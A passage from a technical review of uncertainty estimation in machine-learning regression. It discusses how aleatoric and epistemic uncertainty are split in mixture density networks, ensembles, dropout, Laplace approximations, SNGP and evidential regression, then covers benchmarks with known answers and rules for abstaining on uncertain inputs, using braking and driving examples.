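Earlier papers took this view. *Modelling heterogeneous distributions with an Uncountable Mixture of Asymmetric Laplacians* (2019) used "aleatoric" for problems where the correct answers vary widely even though data are plentiful. *Quantifying Multimodality in World Models* (Sedlmeier, Kölle and colleagues, 2021) treated multimodality as a special kind of aleatoric uncertainty. Some recent applied work also leaves each mixture's variance unsplit and estimates epistemic uncertainty from the variation between networks. Examples are *A Comprehensive Framework for Uncertainty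 Quantification of Voxel-wise Supervised Models* (2025), on MRI scans, and *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Total Kinetic Energy Distributions in Neutron-Induced Fission* (2026).

### One curve, many splits

Even for a distribution with a single peak, the split depends on how one writes the density. A Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, written as one component, has a within-component variance of 1 and a between-component variance of 0, so under the 2018 labels all of its variance counts as noise.

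We can also generate y in two steps, first drawing a centre c from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 0.75, then drawing y from a Gaussian centred on c with variance 0.25. The variances of independent Gaussian steps add, so y is again exactly Gaussian with variance 1. But this version is a mixture with a within-component variance of 0.25 and a between-component variance of 0.75, so under the labels three-quarters of the variance now counts as ignorance. Any other division of the total is possible too. The density of y is the same in every case, so every version has the same NLL on any data, and no amount of data could distinguish them.

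The exact equality needs a continuous range of centres, but a real network has a limited number of components. Ma, Wu and Yang (2024), in *On the best approximation by finite Gaussian mixtures*, determine to within constant factors how many components a given accuracy requires. In practice very few components are enough. Engineers who track moving objects replace one Gaussian with several narrower ones because their approximations work better on narrow distributions. Mikhin and Xiourouppa (2026) review the published methods for doing this in *A flexible and robust approach to univariate Gaussian splitting*.

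One of these recipes uses two equally weighted components with a standard deviation of 0.866. Their means must be at ±0.5 to preserve the total variance of 1, so 0.75 of it is within components and 0.25 is between them. On data from the original Gaussian, the average NLL of this pair is only about 0.0004 higher, so training penalizes it very little. The recipes that Mikhin and Xiourouppa list for three, four and five components have standard deviations of 0.672, 0.518 and 0.442. The within-component variance is then 0.45, 0.27 and 0.20, and the spread of the means makes up nearly all of the rest, so the split changes from one recipe to the next even though nobody's knowledge does.

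Choices made during design and training can therefore move the split:

- **The number of components.** A network with one component always has a between-component variance of zero. At the obstacle it would report the entire 1.01 as noise.
- **Extra terms in the loss.** *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) trains a 15-component model of human driving with a penalty on components that overlap. Such a penalty favours means that lie further apart, however much data there is.
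- **The random start.** When components collapse onto one another during training, as they did in some of the runs that Chen and colleagues reported, variance moves from between the components to within them. Another run on the same data may keep them apart.

The between-component variance is not a reliable measure of the number of peaks either. The two components at ±0.5 form a single peak, because two equal Gaussians show separate peaks only when their means are more than two standard deviations apart. The entropy of the mixture weights is an alternative, but Sedlmeier and colleagues point out that it is high for two identical components, even though together they make one Gaussian.

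### The labels stayed in use

Work on self-driving cars nevertheless adopted the 2018 interpretation. The survey *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (Arnez, Espinoza and colleagues, 2020) repeats the formula and lists mixture networks among the methods that capture both kinds of uncertainty. It rates their computing needs as low and their calibration without correction as poor, citing a steering study in which the networks were overconfident.

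The confusion also appears outside driving. *Gaussian Joint Embeddings For Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) labels the spread of component means "Epistemic / Multi-modal". Its example has three equally weighted components at +0.8, 0 and −0.8, which it describes as equally valid possibilities. The between-component variance is about 0.43, though nothing in the example suggests that data are lacking.

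In *Where to Measure*, Eksen, Oehmcke and Lüdtke (2025) defend the split by treating each component as a "local hypothesis" about the relationship between input and output, so that disagreement between components reflects uncertainty over which hypothesis fits the observations. Their two-component network predicts sea-surface temperature in the western Baltic from whatever sensor readings it receives. They placed up to ten simulated sensors one at a time, choosing each location by the expected reduction in between-component variance from a reading there. This generally led to lower prediction errors, and notably lower negative log-likelihood, than choosing by total variance.

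The defence is partly convincing here, because the network takes sensor readings as input and a new reading can settle which of two temperature patterns is present. But a new reading also narrows the distribution of a network with one Gaussian, where the between-component variance is always zero. Sensor readings can therefore reduce both parts of the variance, so the split does not separate uncertainty that measurement can resolve from uncertainty that it cannot. The experiment covered a single test day, and Eksen and colleagues leave the validation of their epistemic estimates to future work.

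### A warning sign without a guarantee

The remaining argument for using the between-component variance is that, even if its name is wrong, it may rise on unfamiliar inputs. The loss constrains the component means only where there are training data. Elsewhere the means may drift apart, because each is a separate output of the network. The missing-data test by Choi and colleagues is consistent with this explanation.

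Oh, Lee and colleagues ran a larger test in *Towards Defensive Autonomous Driving* (2021), which shares two authors with the 2018 work and keeps its labels. They recorded 42,400 frames of expert driving and about 20,000 frames of deliberately abnormal driving, such as straying from a lane or nearly hitting another car. A ten-component network predicted the driver's acceleration and rate of turn, and they checked whether its uncertainty was higher on the abnormal frames. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a random abnormal frame ranks above a random expert frame, so guessing gives 0.5. For comparison, they used the rebuilding error of an autoencoder, a network trained to compress a scene and rebuild it.

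| Abnormal driving | Between-component variance, one frame | Between-component variance, five frames | Autoencoder error, one frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to keep lane, straight road | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Unstable driving, straight road | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Near-collision, straight road | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Dangerous overtaking, straight road | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Near-collision, crossroads | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.84 |

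The between-component variance detected the driver's own odd behaviour fairly well. With one frame, it performed close to chance on near-collisions and overtaking on straight roads, the cases a safety system most needs to catch. The within-component variance scored below 0.65 throughout, so the between-component variance seems to carry more information about unfamiliar situations.

Such signals can also reverse. On unstable driving on a straight road, the entropy of the mixture weights scored 0.80 with one input frame and 0.33 with five, so with five frames of input the abnormal frames tended to rank below the expert ones. The between-component variance did not reverse in this way, although it depends on the same component weights.

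The NLL is an average over training examples, and no term in it depends on the network's outputs at other inputs, so it guarantees nothing about those outputs. The component means share the same hidden layers, so they can extrapolate together to the same wrong value. The between-component variance also depends on the weights. For two means that lie 2 apart, it is 1 when the weights are equal, but only about 0.04 when they are 0.99 and 0.01.

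In some networks, the between-component variance should eventually fall as inputs move further from the data. Far from the data, the outputs of a network of rectified linear units, a common type, change linearly with distance. Suppose that at distance t beyond the data the two means lie 2t apart and the raw scores behind their weights differ by t. The softmax function makes the smaller weight shrink exponentially, while the squared gap between the means grows only as t². The between-component variance is 0.79 at t = 1, 1.68 at t = 2, 0.66 at t = 5 and 0.02 at t = 10. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore flag the inputs at the first three distances but miss the one at t = 10, the furthest from the data.

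Choi and colleagues instead used tanh units, whose output levels off for large inputs. Far from the data, the between-component variance then settles at a constant that no training example determined. They also found that this variance identified the empty quarter more accurately as they increased weight decay, the penalty on large weights. The size of the variance therefore depends on a training setting as well as on how much data is missing, and a designer who relies on it has to test it on the kinds of unfamiliar input the system may meet.

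## Comparing several models to find what the network does not know

The components of a mixture density network together form a single predicted distribution, so researchers usually estimate what a network does not know by measuring how much several complete predicted distributions disagree. Separately trained networks make similar predictions where training data are plentiful, but their predictions differ where data are missing. In Valdenegro-Toro's example of the intended result, a model fitted to a sine wave between −π and π makes wrong predictions outside that range, but its predicted spread grows there.

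### Average variance and between-model variance

Suppose several networks each predict a Gaussian for the input x, and network m gives the mean μ_m and the variance σ_m². Averaging their densities gives a mixture with one component per network, and the law of total variance applies to it as before:

Var[y | x] = average of the σ_m² + variance of the μ_m

Researchers treat the average of the models' predicted variances as aleatoric uncertainty and the variance between the models' predicted means as epistemic uncertainty. For example, if three networks predict a car's braking distance, their predicted means will usually differ more on gravel, which the training data don't cover, than on wet asphalt, which the data cover well.

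| Road | Predicted means | Predicted variances | Average variance | Between-model variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet asphalt | 9.8, 10.0, 10.2 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 0.03 | 4.03 |
| Gravel | 7, 10, 13 | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The standard deviation of the combined prediction rises from 2.0 m to 3.2 m, entirely because the means disagree. The aleatoric estimate for gravel, an average variance of 4, is also doubtful. None of the networks has data on gravel, so they extrapolate their variances as well as their means.

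The members can also be mixture density networks. Suppose three of them give the left-hand path weights of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 at the obstacle. Their means are then 0.1, 0 and −0.1. Of the total variance of 1.01, only 0.007 is between-model variance, and the remaining 1.003 is correctly counted as aleatoric.

A few members give a noisy estimate. Dividing by the number of members, as the table does, makes the between-model variance of three networks too small by a third on average. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, calculate how much the remaining noise scrambles a ranking of inputs from least to most uncertain. Even if the method were otherwise perfect, the rank correlation with the true order could reach only about 0.7 with 10 members, against 0.97 with 128. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings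 match and 0 when they are unrelated.)

### Four sources of several answers, and what they cost

Training an ensemble is the most direct way to get several models to compare. The members share a design and training data, but they start from different random weights and are trained on the examples in a different order. An ensemble of ten requires ten full training runs and ten passes per prediction.

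Different random starts do not always reveal a lack of data. When a straight line is fitted by least squares, training ends at the same line whatever the starting weights. An ensemble of such models therefore shows no epistemic uncertainty even after ten data points, although ten other points would have given a different line. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, separated the variation due to random starts from the variation due to the data sample for classifiers. They retrained networks on randomly reweighted copies of the data, a procedure called the bootstrap, and used several random starts for each copy. They proved that the bootstrap estimate approaches the ideal Bayesian one as data grow, if the model family contains the truth. In their deep-learning experiments, random starts contributed more variation than resampled data, and ordinary ensembles captured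 the part due to random starts. Ensembles therefore work partly because neural networks are hard to train to a single solution, and the proportions may differ in regression.

Dropout requires training only one network, and each pass with a different random set of units switched off serves as a member of the ensemble. Wizgall and colleagues used 128 passes. Part of the spread in the predictions is fixed by the dropout rate, which the designer chooses. For example, if a model has a single weight, every target is 10, and dropout deletes the weight one time in ten, the best weight is 10. The model then predicts 10 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, so the variance of its predictions is 9 whether it trains on ten examples or ten million. This effect is smaller in large networks, but its cause remains.

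The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network. In its common form it freezes everything except the last layer and treats the last layer's weights as uncertain, with a Gaussian distribution around their trained values. With a single last-layer feature φ(x), the precision of that weight is

Λ = τ + Σ φ(x_i)²/σ²(x_i)

where the sum runs over the training points and τ is the precision assumed before any data arrive. The epistemic variance of the mean at x is φ(x)²/Λ. With τ = 1 and 100 training points that all have φ = 1 and a noise variance of 4, Λ is 26. A new input with φ = 1 then has an epistemic variance of 0.04, and one with φ = 3 has 0.35. With many features, Λ becomes a matrix, but one pass through the network still suffices.

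This works only if an unfamiliar input produces unfamiliar features. Networks often map unrelated inputs onto the features of training points. If gravel also gives φ = 1, the last layer cannot distinguish it from wet asphalt. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) addresses this by limiting how far each layer can stretch any direction, which roughly preserves the distances between inputs in the features. It then replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose predictions are certain near the training data and uncertain far from them. A formula again gives the epistemic variance. In the regression version that Wizgall and colleagues built, however, the separate output for the noise variance does not account for distance from the training data.

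| Method | Networks to train | Work per prediction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 10 | 10 passes | Cost; all members share one model family |
| Dropout | 1 | 128 passes | The dropout rate sets part of the spread |
| Laplace, last layer | 1, then one matrix | 1 pass and a matrix product | Unfamiliar inputs can get familiar features |
| SNGP | 1 with constrained layers, then one matrix | 1 pass and a matrix product | The noise estimate can still extrapolate badly |

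### When the means agree and the distributions do not

Suppose that at the obstacle, network A predicts the correct two-path mixture, with peaks at −1 and +1, and network B predicts a single Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.01. The two predictions have the same mean and variance, so the between-model variance is exactly 0, as if the networks agreed, even though B puts far more probability on a crash.

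Entropy detects the difference. The entropy of a density is the average of minus its logarithm over its own draws, which is the NLL that a perfect forecast would get. It depends on the whole shape. The total entropy of the averaged prediction splits into two parts:

entropy of the averaged prediction = average entropy of the members + mutual information

The average entropy is the aleatoric part, and the mutual information is the epistemic part. The mutual information measures how much an observed y would, on average, help to identify the member that produced it. Network A has an entropy of −0.19 and B has 1.42, for an average of 0.62. The averaged density has an entropy of 1.02, so the mutual information is the difference, 0.40. For two equally weighted members, it ranges from 0, when their distributions are identical, to log 2 ≈ 0.69, when they do not overlap.

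Mutual information also gives disagreement more weight than variance does when the predicted probability is close to 0 or 1. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, Jain and Bates show that with plenty of data, mutual information is approximately the variance of the predicted probability divided by 2p(1 − p). If the members' estimates of a crash probability have a standard deviation of 0.02, the mutual information is about 0.0008 when p is 0.5 and about five times as large, 0.0042, when p is 0.05.

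### A closed-form bound for ensembles of mixtures

The entropy of a Gaussian mixture has no formula, because it contains the logarithm of a sum. Estimating it from random draws is possible, but slow when a program has to score tens of thousands of candidate inputs. In the May 2026 paper that separates the choice of network from the choice of outcome, Guilhoto and colleagues replace the exact entropies with known bounds. For a mixture over one output with weights π_i, means μ_i and variances σ_i²:

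lower bound = −Σ_i π_i log( Σ_j π_j N(μ_i; μ_j, σ_i² + σ_j²) )

upper bound = Σ_i π_i ( −log π_i + ½ log(2πe σ_i²) )

Their score pools the components of all members into one large mixture, then subtracts the average upper bound on the members' entropies from the lower bound on the mixture's entropy. Because this can only underestimate the mixture's entropy and overestimate the members' average, the score never exceeds the true mutual information. For networks A and B, the lower bound is 0.77 and the average upper bound is 0.62, so the score is 0.15, while the true mutual information is 0.40.

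The guarantee is of little use when the score is negative, which is common. Two members that predict the same Gaussian have a mutual information of 0 but a score of −0.15. This shortfall adds up across outputs, so the score is about −3 for 20 outputs. It can also change the ranking of inputs, because it depends on how each member's density is written. If each member's Gaussian is written as two identical components with a weight of ½ each, the score drops to −0.85, though the predictions have not changed. The mutual information does not depend on how the densities are written.

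Guilhoto and colleagues tested the score in active learning, where a program repeatedly chooses which inputs to label next. Ensembles of eight mixture networks started with 100 labelled examples and chose more from a pool of 50,000. The competing rules chose at random, by between-model variance, by spreading the choices over the network's internal features (Core-Set), or by gradient information from the last layer (BAIT). These are the average test NLLs over five runs, after 1,100 labels in the first two problems and 550 in the third:

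| Rule for choosing inputs | Three-Gaussian mixture, 16 outputs | Five coupled particles, 20 outputs | Competing material phases, 1 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.7 | 518 | 2.21 |
| Between-model variance | 32.6 | 122 | 2.06 |
| BAIT | 32.3 | 281 | 2.19 |
| Core-Set | 30.6 | 304 | 1.99 |
| Mutual-information bound | 31.1 | 71 | 1.99 |

The bound clearly did best on one problem and roughly tied with Core-Set on the other two. In that problem, each particle sits in one of two wells, and random kicks may push it into the other. Two networks can predict the same average position for a particle but different wells it may occupy, as A and B do at the obstacle. In the other two problems, the boundary between distributions with one peak and those with several follows the layout of the inputs, so choosing evenly spread inputs is enough to find it.

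Even the best NLL, 71, is poor. By a rough calculation from the equations of the particle system, a forecast that used the same wide Gaussian for every position and every input would score about 30. After 1,100 labels, the best ensemble was still badly overconfident in some cases. The results also depended on how a rule filled each batch of 50. When Guilhoto and colleagues forced the bound's choices to lie far apart, its NLL on the particles rose to 131, slightly worse than plain variance. On the first problem, variance with some randomness in the choice reached 31.0, matching the bound. The experiments support using mutual information where ensemble members disagree about peaks, but only on synthetic problems designed to have them.

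### One network with four outputs

Deep evidential regression, which Amini and colleagues proposed in 2020, tries to obtain both kinds of uncertainty from one network in one pass. For each input, the network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, that describe a distribution over possible Gaussians. Drawing from it means drawing a variance σ² from an inverse-gamma distribution with parameters α and β, then drawing a mean from a Gaussian with centre γ and variance σ²/ν. The two uncertainties follow as averages:

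aleatoric = β/(α − 1)

epistemic = β/(ν(α − 1))

The epistemic part is the aleatoric part divided by ν. The number ν acts like a sample size, since a mean estimated from ν observations, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/ν.

Training sees only values of y, and averaging over all the possible Gaussians leaves a Student's t distribution for y. Many settings of the four outputs give exactly the same one. With γ = 10 and α = 3, each row below gives a Student's t centred on 10, with 6 degrees of freedom and a scale of 2:

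| ν | β | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Any y has the same likelihood in all three rows, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Wizgall and colleagues credit the proof to Jürgens and colleagues (2024). A similar problem arose earlier, where a single Gaussian could be split into narrower ones in many equivalent ways.

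Amini and colleagues added a penalty to the loss, λ|y − γ|(2ν + α), where λ is a chosen weight. The penalty is meant to lower the predicted evidence where the prediction is wrong, and it does select one row. But noise also causes errors. Even when the predicted mean is exactly right, Gaussian noise produces an average absolute error of about 0.8 times its standard deviation. An input with three times the noise therefore gets three times the downward pressure on ν, and its epistemic estimate rises although the network has nothing left to learn about the mean. Meinert and colleagues derived and demonstrated this effect in 2023.

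The method may still be worth keeping because it needs only one training run and one forward pass, and a user who only wants to rank inputs may not care that the scale is arbitrary. This argument holds if the penalty tends to choose splits that rank unfamiliar inputs highest, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Rival definitions of epistemic uncertainty

Any experiment needs a true value to compare with, and that value depends on the definition. Suppose a network predicts a braking distance of 13 m on a new surface. The functions that remain plausible given the training data predict average distances with a mean of 10 m and a variance of 4 m². The noise variance is also 4 m², and the true average distance is 13 m.

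Under the Bayesian definition, epistemic uncertainty is the spread of the plausible functions, here 4. This definition suits a learner, who cannot know which plausible function is true. In practice, each method computes the spread under its own assumptions. For example, an ensemble of models that are all too simple may predict 12.9, 13.0 and 13.1, which gives an epistemic variance of 0.007.

A risk-based definition uses the squared gap between the prediction and the true average, which is 0 here. This is the error that affects the user, and it includes error from a model that is too simple. But the network was right by luck. It had hardly any data on this surface, and a value of 0 leaves out the uncertainty caused by that lack of data.

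A third definition averages the squared gap over the training sets that might have been drawn. This helps in choosing a training procedure, because it measures how well the procedure performs in general. It is less useful for judging a single trained network, because the average includes training sets that the network was not trained on.

Wizgall and colleagues propose posterior risk, the expected loss of the prediction in use, averaged over the functions that remain plausible. With squared error it has three parts:

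posterior risk = noise variance + variance of the plausible functions + (prediction − their mean)²

For the new surface this is 4 + 4 + 9 = 17. The noise variance of 4 is aleatoric, and the remaining 13 is epistemic. They call the last term, 9, the deployment gap. Between-model variance cannot capture it, because an error shared by all the models does not make their predictions differ.

Computing posterior risk requires knowing which functions were plausible before any data arrived, and nobody knows that outside a simulation. So Wizgall and colleagues propose it as a benchmark for testing methods, not as something a network could output.

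### A benchmark with known answers

The simulation, built in August 2026, uses the inputs of 13 real tabular datasets, such as the properties of concrete mixes and white wines, and discards the original targets. For each task, it draws a function at random from a known family, evaluates it at the real inputs and adds Gaussian noise of known variance. It then computes which functions from that family remain plausible given the training sample and stores 1,000 of them. The noise variance is therefore known exactly at every test point, and the stored functions give a close estimate of the epistemic terms.

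Each task's true function came from a Gaussian process, a sum of 200 decision trees or a small neural network. The noise was constant, rose smoothly, peaked in two regions or jumped at a boundary. The training inputs either covered the whole range or left out the outermost fifth. Combining these options with 13 datasets gave 312 conditions, each run with ten random seeds. Wizgall and colleagues confirmed that the central 90% of the stored functions contained the true one 90% of the time.

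The comparison covered 17 methods, including Gaussian processes, tree ensembles and neural networks. Each was tuned on the NLL of its total prediction, so the tuning did not favor any particular split. Each method's score was the rank correlation between its estimates and the true values.

The correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty, measured as posterior risk without the noise term, and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. A variational Gaussian process that models the noise as a second function and the SNGP network with a variance output agreed best with both targets. Evidential regression and direct epistemic prediction did worst. Direct epistemic prediction trains a second network to predict the first one's squared error, then subtracts the same noise level for every input, so when the noise varies, some of it remains in the estimate. The result for evidential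 regression counts against the practical defence that it still ranks inputs usefully, because this test measured only ranking.

In the benchmark, every method's epistemic estimate followed the spread of the plausible functions more closely than it followed posterior risk, and it followed the realised squared gap only weakly. The spread and posterior risk differ by the deployment gap, so these results confirm that the methods largely miss error that comes from a biased prediction. Finding such errors requires held-out data with known answers.

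The benchmark also measured the rank correlation between each method's aleatoric and epistemic estimates. Some correlation is correct, because noise makes the underlying function harder to infer. The correlation between the true noise variance and the true spread of plausible functions was 0.42. For the estimates, it was 0.36 with the ten-network ensemble, 0.46 with SNGP, 0.50 with dropout and 0.57 with evidential regression. A boosted-tree version of evidential regression reached 1.00, so its epistemic estimate added no information to its aleatoric one. Guilhoto and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark in which such correlations often exceeded 0.94 for modern methods, and take this as evidence that the two kinds of uncertainty remain hard to separate in practice. Most of the methods tested in 2026 look much better, with correlations closer to the true 0.42. A plausible correlation does not prove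 that the estimates are accurate, though, because the methods ranked differently by this measure than by agreement with the truth.

The same three methods ranked best and the same two ranked worst for all three function families. The best three also included an exact Gaussian process with constant noise. Methods did better when the data came from a matching family, and tree methods climbed about four places when trees had generated the data.

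Several features of the design favoured the best-performing methods. The datasets had at most 21 inputs and the training samples at most 4,771 examples, which suits Gaussian processes. The simulated neural networks were small and produced smooth functions, as Wizgall and colleagues acknowledge. The ensembles had ten members, so sampling noise alone would have limited their correlation to about 0.7. All the noise was Gaussian, so every true distribution had a single peak, and the results are not evidence about mixture networks or mutual information. They also may not apply to camera images.

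One of the experiments suggests an easy improvement. Wizgall and colleagues retrained eight neural-network methods with the layer constraint that SNGP uses. For the four methods that compute epistemic uncertainty from one network's features, including Laplace and evidential regression, the correlation between their estimates and the epistemic part of posterior risk rose by 0.10 to 0.11. Strong weight decay, used as a control, produced at most half of this gain. The constraint did not help ordinary ensembles or dropout, which estimate uncertainty from disagreement between predictions, and it made one sampling method worse.

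### The red-wine test

Without true values for epistemic uncertainty, researchers usually test estimates of it by checking whether they are higher on data from another source. Wizgall and colleagues checked this substitute test with networks trained on the white-wine inputs, using AUROC to measure how well each method's epistemic estimate separated 1,500 red wines from 1,500 unseen white ones.

Red wines lie far from white ones in their chemical measurements. Distance from the centre of the training data, adjusted for the spread of each measurement, was enough to separate them with a score of 0.982. On this test, the methods ranked much as they did on the main benchmark. Wizgall and colleagues then kept only red and white wines at matching distances, about 134 of each per run. These red wines still had different combinations of features, such as less sulphur dioxide and more acidity, and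 a classifier trained on the labels could separate them from the white wines with a score of 0.954.

| Method | All wines | Wines at matched distances |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Ensemble trained on subsamples | 0.960 | 0.639 |
| Dropout | 0.937 | 0.528 |
| Laplace, last layer | 0.933 | 0.424 |
| SNGP | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Variational Gaussian process | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| Evidential regression | 0.482 | 0.569 |

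The two ensembles now came first, and the ranking had little or no relation to the one on the main benchmark. The ensembles correctly gave the red wines higher uncertainty. When the functions came from a Gaussian process, the true spread of plausible functions was 1.36 times as large for the matched red wines as for the white ones. The ensemble's estimate was 1.49 times as large, the variational Gaussian process's was 1.05 times as large, and SNGP's was 0.85 times as large. However, the variational Gaussian process and SNGP followed the true spread from one white wine to the next much better than the ensemble did. A method can therefore measure epistemic uncertainty well on familiar data and still fail to detect an unfamiliar combination of ordinary values.

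Even the true spread separated the matched wines with a score of only 0.643, so a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would have been a mediocre detector of unfamiliar inputs. Some inputs from another source lie where the function is already well determined, and a good estimate should not flag them. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is therefore a different task from measuring what remains to be learned. The evidence is one change of data with a small matched sample, but a single counterexample is enough to show that an estimate can do well at the second task without doing well at the first.

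Separating the two kinds of uncertainty still helped detection. When Wizgall and colleagues added the aleatoric estimate to the score on the full set of wines, most of the neural networks got worse. A Laplace variant whose prior describes functions instead of weights fell from 0.950 to 0.619.

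## Deciding when to abstain

An uncertainty estimate makes a system safer only if it changes what the system does. The simplest change is to abstain when the uncertainty is high. The designer has to choose an uncertainty score and a threshold, then check the predictions the system still makes.

### The rule and its curve

Most abstention rules compute a score s(x) for each input, such as the predicted variance, and accept the input if the score is at most a threshold t. The acceptance rate is the share of inputs accepted, and the selective risk is the average loss on those inputs. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) defines both and, like most of this literature, uses the term "coverage" for the acceptance rate.

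Suppose a model has made five predictions, and the true answers are now known:

| Input | Predicted variance | Actual squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 1.5 |
| C | 2 | 0.9 |
| D | 4 | 6.4 |
| E | 9 | 3.0 |

Accepting all five gives a selective risk of 2.4. A threshold of 5 rejects E and lowers the risk to 2.25, and a threshold of 3 also rejects D and lowers it to 0.87. Plotting the selective risk against the acceptance rate for every threshold gives a curve, which is lower for a better score.

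The lowest possible curve comes from an oracle that rejects the inputs with the largest actual errors. It would reject D first, giving a risk of 1.4 at the same 80% acceptance rate. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2026) uses the distance between a method's curve and the oracle's as one measure of how well the method ranks inputs. No real score can match the oracle, because part of each error is noise that can't be predicted from the input. If the noise is equally large everywhere and the model is accurate, the score's curve is flat and abstaining does not lower the risk.

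A rule can achieve a low selective risk by rejecting almost everything, so two rules can be compared on selective risk only at the same acceptance rate.

### The best rule for squared error

Suppose that rejecting an input costs a fixed amount λ, in the same units as the loss. The total cost to minimise is then

average of (y − f(x))² over accepted inputs × acceptance rate + λ × rejection rate

The decision at one input does not affect the loss at any other, so the best rule can treat each input separately. The expected loss from accepting x is Var[Y | x] + (f(x) − E[Y | x])², by the decomposition of squared error in the first section. The second term is zero if f(x) is the conditional mean, so the best rule predicts the conditional mean and rejects x when the conditional variance exceeds λ.

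With λ = 6 m² in the braking example, the system would answer on wet asphalt, where the total variance is 4.03 m², and abstain on gravel, where it is 10 m². The same argument works for any loss, with the system abstaining when even the best answer has an expected loss greater than λ. According to Dombry and Zaoui, Chow first explored the reject option in 1957, and Zaoui and colleagues analysed the regression version in 2020.

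A real system has only estimates of the mean and the variance. If its mean is wrong at x, the expected loss from accepting is larger than the variance, and the rule will accept some inputs that it should reject.

### Whole distributions and a fixed rejection rate

When the output is a whole distribution and the loss is the CRPS, the lowest expected loss at x is the CRPS entropy of the true distribution. The best rule therefore rejects x when this entropy exceeds λ and otherwise predicts the true distribution.

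The penalty for a rejection is often hard to set, but a hospital may know that its doctors can review 10% of the cases. Dombry and Zaoui prove that the best rule for a fixed rejection rate is still a threshold on the entropy. Finding the threshold requires no extra labels, because the rejection rate depends only on the inputs.

1. Train any model of the conditional distribution on labelled data.
2. Take a separate set of N unlabelled inputs and compute the entropy of the predicted distribution for each one.
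3. Add a tiny random number to each entropy to break ties. Dombry and Zaoui used numbers up to 10⁻¹⁰.
4. For a rejection rate of 10%, set the threshold at the value that 90% of these entropies fall below.
5. For a new input, compute the entropy in the same way and reject the input if it is above the threshold.

The average gap between the achieved and intended rejection rates shrinks like N^(−1/2) for any data distribution, but only if the new inputs come from the same source as the unlabelled ones.

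Dombry and Zaoui tested the procedure on three datasets, using a random forest and a nearest-neighbour method to predict the distributions. On the concrete data, about 200 unlabelled inputs were enough to reach a 10% target on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points over 100 repetitions. The average CRPS on the accepted test cases was as follows:

| Rejection rate | Toxicity, forest | Toxicity, neighbours | Concrete, forest | Concrete, neighbours | Airfoil noise, forest | Airfoil noise, neighbours |
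|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.65 | 0.85 | 3.55 | 5.80 | 1.53 | 3.41 |
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.69 | 2.61 | 4.56 | 1.11 | 2.73 |
| 90% | 0.37 | 0.44 | 1.92 | 3.63 | 0.78 | 2.10 |

Rejecting half the inputs lowered the forest's CRPS by 26% to 29%. But on concrete and airfoil noise, the forest did better when it made predictions for every input than the neighbour method did on only the 10% where it was most confident. Improving the model can therefore reduce error more than abstaining with a poor one.

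Wrongly rejecting or accepting an input increases the expected loss by |entropy − λ|. Mistakes near the threshold λ therefore do little harm, and the entropy estimates only need to be accurate enough to put inputs on the correct side of it.

A threshold set by rejection rate depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every predicted variance by the same factor changes no decision. A threshold set by cost also depends on their size. If the predicted variances were a quarter of the true ones, gravel would appear to have a variance of 2.5, and the system would answer on gravel. Rescaling the variances corrects their size but not errors in their order. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) makes the corresponding point for classifiers, that calibration alone cannot correct ranking errors.

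### When the two scores disagree

The variance and the CRPS entropy can rank the same inputs differently. These three distributions have almost equal variances:

| Distribution of y | Variance | CRPS entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture of Gaussians at −1 and +1, each with variance 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.53 |
| One Gaussian with variance 1 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 0 with probability 99%, 10 with probability 1% | 0.99 | 0.10 |

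A variance threshold of 1.005 would reject the mixture and accept the Gaussian, while a CRPS entropy threshold of 0.55 would do the opposite. The CRPS entropy is half the average distance between two independent draws. Two draws from the mixture are equally likely to fall on the same path, about 0.11 apart on average, or on different paths, about 2 apart. Their average distance is therefore about 1.06, which gives an entropy of 0.53. For the Gaussian, the average distance is 1.13 and the entropy is about 0.56.

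The last row matters more for safety. A loss of 10 that occurs once in a hundred cases gives nearly the same variance as the Gaussian, because variance squares the distance, but less than a fifth of the Gaussian's CRPS entropy. A rule based on CRPS entropy would therefore accept this input at a much stricter threshold than the Gaussian, so CRPS entropy is the wrong score if rare, large losses are the main concern.

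At the obstacle, neither score clearly separates the first two distributions, although only the Gaussian assigns a substantial probability to a collision. A system meant to avoid collisions should therefore compute its abstention score from the probability of a collision or the harm it would cause.

### Which part of the uncertainty to threshold

The rule with a fixed cost uses the total variance. It depends only on how large the error is likely to be, so the system does not have to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

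Noise should not affect the decision to abstain when the input then goes to someone who faces the same noise. Suppose the model's expected squared error is the noise variance plus an epistemic part. A human expert has the same noise variance, an epistemic part of 1, and a fee equivalent to 2 units of squared error. The noise variance cancels in the comparison, so the system should call the expert only when its own epistemic part is greater than 3.

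| Road | Noise variance | Model's epistemic part | Expected cost, model | Expected cost, expert | Rule with fixed cost of 6 | Rule with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet asphalt | 4 | 0.03 | 4.03 | 7 | Answer | Answer |
| Gravel | 4 | 6 | 10 | 7 | Abstain | Call expert |
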